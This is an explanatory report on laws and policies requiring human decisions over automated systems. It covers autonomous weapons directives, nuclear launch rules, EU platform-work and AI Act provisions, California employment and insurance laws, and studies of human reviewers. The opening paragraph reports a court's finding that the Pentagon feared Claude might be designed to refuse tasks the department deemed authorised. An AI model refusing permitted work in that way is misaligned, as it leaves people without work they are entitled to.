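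In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge replied that the statute does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

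CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider, and that a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law in August. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The courts are interpreting procurement law and the company's constitutional rights, and none of the rulings settles whether a person has to approve an attack.

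### The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026

President Trump made the Pentagon's position on suppliers general policy in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the defence and intelligence agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

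Section 3 gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update must respect the chain of command and agree with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and commanders to remain accountable for privacy and civil liberties.

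The memorandum's stated reasons are that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the government dependent on single suppliers, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight". The word "human" appears only in this complaint about competitors, and the memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

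The memorandum's closest equivalent to human judgment over the use of force is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop satisfies this definition, and so might a technician who reads the logs the next day and adjusts the software. Replacing human judgment with controllability would clearly soften the requirement, but the memorandum doesn't present it as a replacement, and the Pentagon could add it to the existing standard. AP reads the memorandum as acknowledging the need for oversight of autonomous weapons, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it will ensure "responsible use".

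The annual review could matter as much as the first update. The department took more than ten years to replace the 2012 directive. The CSIS researchers welcome a fixed cycle because the technology changes quickly. A yearly review also gives officials a regular chance to relax a rule that has become inconvenient, or to tighten one after an accident. Small yearly changes are harder for outsiders to follow than one large revision, especially if each looks routine.

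Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, was more worried about the 90 days. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty update could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary might manipulate a badly tested weapon into carrying out such an attack. Allies might then restrict American access to their bases, he wrote. He asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about the letter. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. This is a good reason to expect careful testing, but a weaker reason to expect that people will keep choosing the targets, because a weapon can work reliably even when its software selects them.

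### No sign of a new directive

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but no updated directive seems to have appeared by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the most recent detailed report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomy, does not mention one. The report is about a new command for drones and robots that Hegseth announced on 30 September. In a memo of 30 November, the officials setting up the command listed deadlines for nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress. They want the command working by October 2027.

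The Pentagon may have missed the president's deadline, or it may have finished an update without publishing it. The second is plausible, since the April targeting doctrine went unreported for two months. The defence committees in Congress should know, because the secretary has to notify them of any change. Unless a new version exists, the January 2023 text remains in force, with its undefined standard and its senior review.

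Outside experts have suggested changes that would make the directive apply to more decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asks for a more precise account of when an operator has selected a "specific target group". In its example, a swarm of drones is launched at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may hunt them one by one, the software has to decide which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, so the operator's choice no longer determines what the drones hit. The directive does not clearly state whether the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous in that case.

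The CSIS researchers would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that assigns targets and directs weapons. The directive currently covers such software only if it is part of a weapon system. The researchers argue that the directive already defines autonomy by who selects and engages the target, and that software in a headquarters can do both. They favour much more autonomy in war, so they are unlikely to be trying to obstruct it.

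### Writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law

On 10 June, five days after the president signed his memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would put the central phrase of Directive 3000.09 into law. The provision largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the provision's supporters are not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces.

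A statute would be harder to change than a directive, because removing a phrase from it takes an act of Congress. The defense secretary can delete a phrase from a directive, and the president has now told him to reopen this one every year.

The committee's wording is also stricter than the directive's, which could matter more than the text's legal rank. The directive requires designers to build weapons that *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, while the committee's text requires the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. If a weapon had a well-designed control panel but operators never looked at it, the weapon might meet the directive's design standard, but it would not meet the committee's.

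Neither text settles what "appropriate" means, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, according to Just Security. NOTUS found that the committee's text does not explain what the required judgment would look like. If Congress enacts the phrase without a definition, the Pentagon will keep deciding what satisfies it. It's also hard to see who could challenge those decisions in court, since the people most affected would usually be foreigners in a war zone. Enforcement would depend mainly on the congressional committees that receive the reports.

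In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) try to divide "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two, but they define the levels by risk. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure to work as designed would pose little or no risk to human life, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The section defining these levels does not state how much judgment a person must exercise at either one, and it requires the same review for autonomous weapons at both levels.

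The specific duties in the committee's text would probably constrain weapon designers more than the phrase would. Systems must allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. Horowitz thinks his hypothetical missile, which nobody can override after launch, meets the directive's standard. Under the committee's text, the missile's designers would have to explain how anyone could supervise it or intervene. A timer that disarms the missile might count as a means of termination, but the operator would still have little ability to supervise it.

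Coons and Reed's own bill would exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary has reviewed it, found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notified the defence committees, each of which would have 30 days to veto the exemption. The bill would also exempt supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks, which the directive already exempts from its senior review.

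Their bill is looser than the directive in one respect. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage, while the bill requires verification by only one under secretary, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the weapon enters service. But each verification would expire after three years, and weapons exempt under the directive would need a review unless the bill also exempts them.

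Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months, which is the usual argument against fixed rules in this field. A vague phrase is less likely than a precise one to become outdated, and this is perhaps the best argument for putting the existing wording into law. Horowitz defends the directive's flexibility but thinks Congress could usefully enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

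In mid-November Congress had not yet negotiated or passed the final bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected Congress to agree on the bill only when it also agreed on defence spending. If the provisions fail this time, they may get another chance. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

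### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate" at the United Nations

The states in the UN convention on conventional weapons began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Their main dispute over autonomous weapons was whether to start work on a binding treaty. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. Reuters reported that the chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

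The conference ended in a compromise just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter that draws on reports by the Guardian, Reuters and others. Thoeni said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The resulting instrument may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian. The Guardian's headline said the talks had collapsed, while Thoeni called the outcome a significant step.

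American diplomats argued that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it. They also said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and repeated their earlier claim that automation can protect civilians. The speed argument resembles the reasoning behind the annual review of Directive 3000.09. Governments that can update rules quickly can also relax them quickly, and a country that had only endorsed a guideline would not break a treaty by departing from it.

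Press reports differ on which countries resisted a binding text. The Guardian lists France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but the American broadcaster NPR reported at the start of the conference that both were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and that the United States had sought a consensus.

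A mandate to "negotiate" would have committed all member states to work on a binding text, whereas the agreed wording lets a government that wants only guidelines argue for them until 2028. Even a mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a treaty, because every member state has to agree to decisions under the convention, so Russia or the United States could have blocked the result.

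## Requirements that were kept or strengthened

Requirements for human decisions have survived or become stricter in several areas, as Article 22 of the GDPR did in the SCHUFA ruling. Governments that could not agree in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on conventional autonomous weapons have found it easier to agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The other examples are rules on dismissals and medical insurance, and the EU's AI Act, whose requirement has been delayed.

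### Nuclear weapons

The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. Two later texts and one proposal on the same subject differ in wording and legal force.

| Text | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
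| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, with no means of verification |
| Section 1638, defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the "principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but only a statement of policy, with no penalty |
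| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | A prohibition, if Congress enacts it |

The posture review is the broadest of the four because it includes the actions that *inform* a president's decision. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, refers only to human actions in carrying out the decision. Suppose early-warning software reports 200 incoming missiles, and a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch. Officers carry out every step, but the only reason for the launch comes from software. The section's general reference to "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" might cover this case. But Congress also wrote in the section that AI could strengthen early-warning networks, provided the government takes "particular care".

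Descriptions of these texts tend to make them sound stronger than they are. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. A sentence about what AI "should not" do cannot ensure that. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the requirement of positive human action as a policy on which Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima. The two presidents affirmed "human control" over a decision, which is less specific and could mean several things short of a human action at each step.

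The Senate committee's draft would be the first of these texts to forbid anything outright. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. However, according to the Arms Control Association, the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Software could still draw up the list of targets a president chooses from.

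The ban could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators have been working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

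As far as anyone has disclosed, people already made the decision to launch before these texts were written, so the texts kept a requirement more than they strengthened one. They may still be useful later, because an official who wanted to automate more of the process would have to explain why the written policy no longer applied.

### Suspending a platform worker in the EU

The firmest wording is in the Platform Work Directive, which the European Union adopted in October 2024. It covers people who get their work through an app or website, such as drivers and couriers, including the self-employed. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision, "shall be taken by a human being".

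This sentence is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it does not contain the word "solely" and has no exceptions for contracts, consent or national law. A platform cannot justify automatic suspensions as necessary for its contract with the driver, and the Commission's proposal to loosen the GDPR's contract exception would not change that.

The directive does not define what it means for a human to take a decision. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which is useful because an employer may resent a reviewer who often overrules its software. Read literally, these conditions apply to the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems. A platform would probably fail if it argued that this excludes the clerk who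 confirms suspensions, especially in Amsterdam, where the appeal court has already rejected Uber's human reviews as symbolic.

Workers also have rights when a person has considered the case properly. Article 11 covers decisions that software has "taken or supported", so a driver whom a manager suspends on the software's advice must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The British and Californian privacy rules give people no such right once a competent human is involved. The driver can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The article's heading, "Human review", and the duty to provide a trained contact person both suggest that a person must do the reviewing, but the text does not expressly require it. An explicit requirement would have been safer, given the argument over Brazil's Article 20.

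Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. That power might have helped the drivers who sued Uber.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a courier generally needs the national law before taking a platform to court. National laws may go further than the directive, but governments must not use it to justify reducing platform workers' existing protection.

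Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has threatened her, someone has to be available to suspend the account. A large company can pay for a night shift, but a delivery firm with 50 couriers may have to phone its owner. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, by contrast, let platforms suspend a driver immediately for serious conduct and give the driver a chance to respond afterwards.

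### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, on 13 October 2025. He accepted that unregulated software can harm workers, but wrote that the bill placed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). He also thought its limits on the use of customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good performance. He wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked, since they partly overlapped with the bill.

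The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower version, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets two requirements that apply from 1 July 2027. An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

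The second test matters more, because an employer could try to satisfy the first with a click. It also addresses a weakness in the state's privacy rules, under which a business does not have to notify the person if a reviewer was properly involved. SB 947 requires an employer that relied primarily on software to tell the employee so in a separate written notice, even if a human confirmed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

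An employer can still claim that the software was only a secondary factor. The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects litigation over the gap. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, but in California, once someone has shown that an automated system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause setting out this burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissals. The wording looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and a court would probably read it that way.

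The corroboration could be weak, because the California statute lets the reviewer use the same data from which the software produced its output. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a stricter rule, under which a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. Suppose a warehouse system flags an employee for three idle hours because her scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same three idle hours. Her supervisor could explain what happened, but the reviewer doesn't have to ask. The statute gives the reviewer something close to a veto but sets no standard for the reviewer's training.

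The law omits much of what was in the vetoed bill, SB 7. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and required notice before an employer used most tools. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also narrowed the second bill. They removed its coverage of account deactivations, a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data, and a provision that let workers themselves sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now mainly responsible for enforcement, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement that includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

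Most app-based drivers in California are independent contractors, so SB 947 will generally not protect them. The EU wrote its rule for this kind of worker. SB 947 still strengthens the requirement for employees, because the state's labour code had no such prohibition before.

### Medical necessity in California

California's SB 1120 of 2024, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, applies when a health insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care wholly or partly on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

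Because the prohibition says "in whole or in part", an insurer cannot defend an automated refusal by pointing out that software was only one of several factors, a defense left open by laws that say "solely". The insurer can probably still approve requests automatically, since the prohibition lists only denials, delays and changes, though the sentence about who determines medical necessity is broader. Allowing automatic approvals would make sense, because a patient who gets the treatment has little need for further review by the insurer.

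Long before insurers began using AI to review care, California allowed only licensed clinicians to deny it on medical grounds. The law mainly made sure that insurers could not treat software as an exception. A wilful violation by a health plan can be prosecuted as a crime, which is a much heavier sanction than $500.

In September 2026 the state extended the principle from decisions about paying for care to decisions about providing it. Another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, PYMNTS reports.

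### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers far more decisions than any of these laws, but most of it does not require a person to decide. It is a design standard, like the American weapons directive. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

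- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an employer could meet the design standard with software that rejects applicants by itself, as long as a trained employee monitors it and can intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether the employer may reject applicants without a human decision.

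Biometric identification is the exception. If a system recognises someone remotely, for example by comparing faces in a station with a watchlist, nobody may act on the match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is a real human-in-the-loop rule, and it is stricter than most because it requires two people. However, the second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and authorities have the most reason to use the technology.

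None of this applies yet. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in June, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date back a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That was true, and companies would struggle to build "effective" oversight without a specification to follow.

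The postponement softens Article 14, itself a new requirement, for 16 months. During that time, organisations may deploy systems that the original timetable would have required them to build for human oversight. The act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start probably means that more systems never have to comply. The Commission did not propose to change the wording of Article 14, so the postponement looks like a smaller change than the one proposed to Article 22.

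### Why these requirements survived

A handful of cases cannot establish why some requirements last, but four explanations seem plausible: the rule covers few decisions, the victim is identifiable, an organised group defends the rule, or a mistake would be catastrophic. Each explanation fits some of the cases but not others.

The number of decisions explains the EU rule on platform work fairly well. More than 28 million people work through digital platforms in the EU, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council formally adopts platform directive to improve working conditions* (2024). If platforms suspended or closed 1% of accounts in a year, people would have to make 280,000 decisions. At ten minutes each, that is about 47,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time jobs across the whole EU. Software can still assign every ride and set every price. But health insurers also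 process very large numbers of requests, and California requires a clinician, whose time is expensive, for each refusal on medical grounds. This may be because insurers already employed the clinicians, since it is easier to require companies to keep a person in a process than to add one.

Dismissed workers and patients may be better placed to challenge a decision than people in the other cases, because they usually know that something has gone wrong and often know enough to dispute it. The patient also has a doctor who has already said that the treatment is needed. Job applicants rarely know why they were rejected, and California dropped hiring from its second bill. Having an identifiable victim doesn't separate these cases from the others, since a refused loan applicant is also identifiable and has a grievance, yet Britain lifted its ban for most loans.

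That change is also some evidence for the third explanation. The California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis for the Senate, names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the source of the bill. Unions represent employees far more than applicants, and the final law protects employees. The state's medical association likewise sponsored the law on insurers. But unions had also supported the 2025 bill, which Newsom vetoed. In Brazil, civil-society groups and a majority of the legislators voting wanted to restore the human reviewer, but they lost. An organised group seems to help most when it asks for something narrow. The EU directive doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it covers self-employed couriers, who are harder to organise than employees.

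Catastrophic stakes explain why rival governments could agree on nuclear weapons, but not why the rule is not binding. It is a statement of what AI "should not" do in launching nuclear weapons, while the rule on suspending a courier's account is binding and carries large fines. Governments may have agreed on the nuclear principle partly because they give up little by doing so at present, as no president gains much by letting software decide on a launch. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see more benefit in automatic retaliation, and would then find the commitment harder to keep. For conventional weapons, where autonomy offers clear military advantages, the same Senate committee asked only for "appropriate" human judgment.

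This suggests a fifth explanation, which is how much people give up by keeping the requirement. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to weaken as the benefits of ignoring them grow. The AI Act fits that expectation, because its oversight duties cover uses that many companies want to automate, and the EU postponed them just before they were due. The SCHUFA ruling does not fit, because lenders save a great deal by relying on the enormous number of scores that credit agencies produce, and loan applicants have no union. One applicant complained, and the judges could rule without a legislative majority because they were interpreting a law already in force.

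## What human reviewers do in practice

When a government softens a requirement for human decisions, how much people lose depends partly on what reviewers did while it applied. If they confirmed nearly everything the machine recommended, removing them changes few outcomes. Some evidence about reviewers at work comes from Polish job centres and an American insurer, and several experiments have tested how well people judge a machine's advice.

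### Clerks in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The software scored 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and interview answers, and a clerk then accepted or refused the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, around 30% of people ended up in the third group, to whom the centres offered little. Early statistics suggested that clerks changed the result in just under one case in 100.

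A low rate of changes does not prove that the clerks were careless, because the software might have been right about the other 990 people. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. An official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work, though GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the figure as 44% of job centre staff. Many clerks were therefore accepting results from a tool they did not find useful.

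AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons why clerks tended not to disagree with the computer. They mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if they disagreed and somebody later questioned the decision.

The official count may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. During the interview, clerks had to choose which of 22 options best matched the person's account of their main obstacle to finding work. GISWatch reports that clerks sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the person's wishes. A clerk who did this by choosing a different option would have changed the outcome without overriding the software. In many other cases, the computer in effect made the decision. *How Context Matters*, a July 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that researchers have focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their working conditions. It finds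 that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how clerks oversaw the software.

The unemployed had no right to challenge the profile or demand that a person reconsider it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, examined statistics from 100 job centres, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on the formal ground that the government, not parliament, had decided what data the software could use.

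### Refusals at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with former employees, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PXDX. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

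The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna's health plans later sued the company in California, arguing that it had not reviewed claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, as state rules require.

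One patient, himself a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor had spent longer on the case than the first, but the extra time alone was not enough to correct the error. Few patients reach an outside reviewer. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, or about 15,000 of the 300,000.

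The cost of a proper review had also protected patients whose claims no doctor reviewed, because refusing a small claim could cost more than paying it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PXDX list, and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor had had to read each file, many of those refusals would probably have cost more than they saved. Some of the claims that Cigna used to pay without review were presumably for tests that the patients did not need, and the executive who developed the system argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care.

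### Automation bias and bad overrides

Cigna's doctors had no time to think, but even reviewers with plenty of time are prone to automation bias, which causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the software's advice despite evidence against it, for example by refusing a borrower as a bad risk when the file shows that she has repaid every loan.

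Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews the research and concludes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Reviewers can also disagree with software too often, or in the wrong cases. American judges frequently override recommendations to release a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

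A high rate of disagreement is no better proof of careful review than a low one. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects one in ten at random will correct about 10 errors but also reject about 90 correct recommendations, so errors rise from 100 to about 180. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer can tell which recommendations are wrong.

### Experiments with officials and professionals

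Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to other advisers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. But whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, people followed it more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

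The third experiment involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to be careful, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

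In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair and others from a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased.

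A rate of 55% is far from blind obedience, but the professionals rejected the biased system's advice no more often than the fair system's, so their independence did not filter out the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants had biases of their own. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

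Case-by-case review may also be badly suited to finding discrimination. If software ranks one woman below one man, the ranking may be reasonable. A discriminatory pattern becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions, and a reviewer who considers each file conscientiously may never see it. Someone has to compare the results for whole groups, as New York's bias audits are meant to do.

Language models also make review harder because they can give fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. Older studies that Green cites found that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the software reached it. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such output critically. For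 half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians' diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those given the unaltered advice.

The trial was small, and it used a 2024 model that made far more errors than a good system would. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but this will not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier, because a reviewer who finds an error in one case out of 500, rather than one out of two, has less reason to keep checking and may stop looking.

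### Green's argument against human-oversight rules

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on the human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The sample is not representative, since ten of the documents concern American risk assessment tools that he chose partly because they were controversial. But his argument depends less on the sample than on whether people can do what such policies require.

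Green thinks these requirements mostly cannot work. A nominal human step is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions, and the ban does not cover the many government decisions in which an official already has the last word. Giving officials discretion does not help if they choose badly which recommendations to override. Green doubts that the usual criteria for meaningful involvement would help either. Judges already have the authority to disagree with software, and they use it badly. Explanations of the software's reasoning have not made people better at spotting its mistakes, and reviewers who mean to weigh everything still give more weight to whatever the software emphasises.

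His second objection is that oversight rules help justify the use of flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because software that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

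Human oversight can also shift the blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would put the responsibility on the leaders who chose to use such a system.

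He would instead make agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show in writing that the use is acceptable. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software. The agency would then consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In the remaining cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the software helps them.

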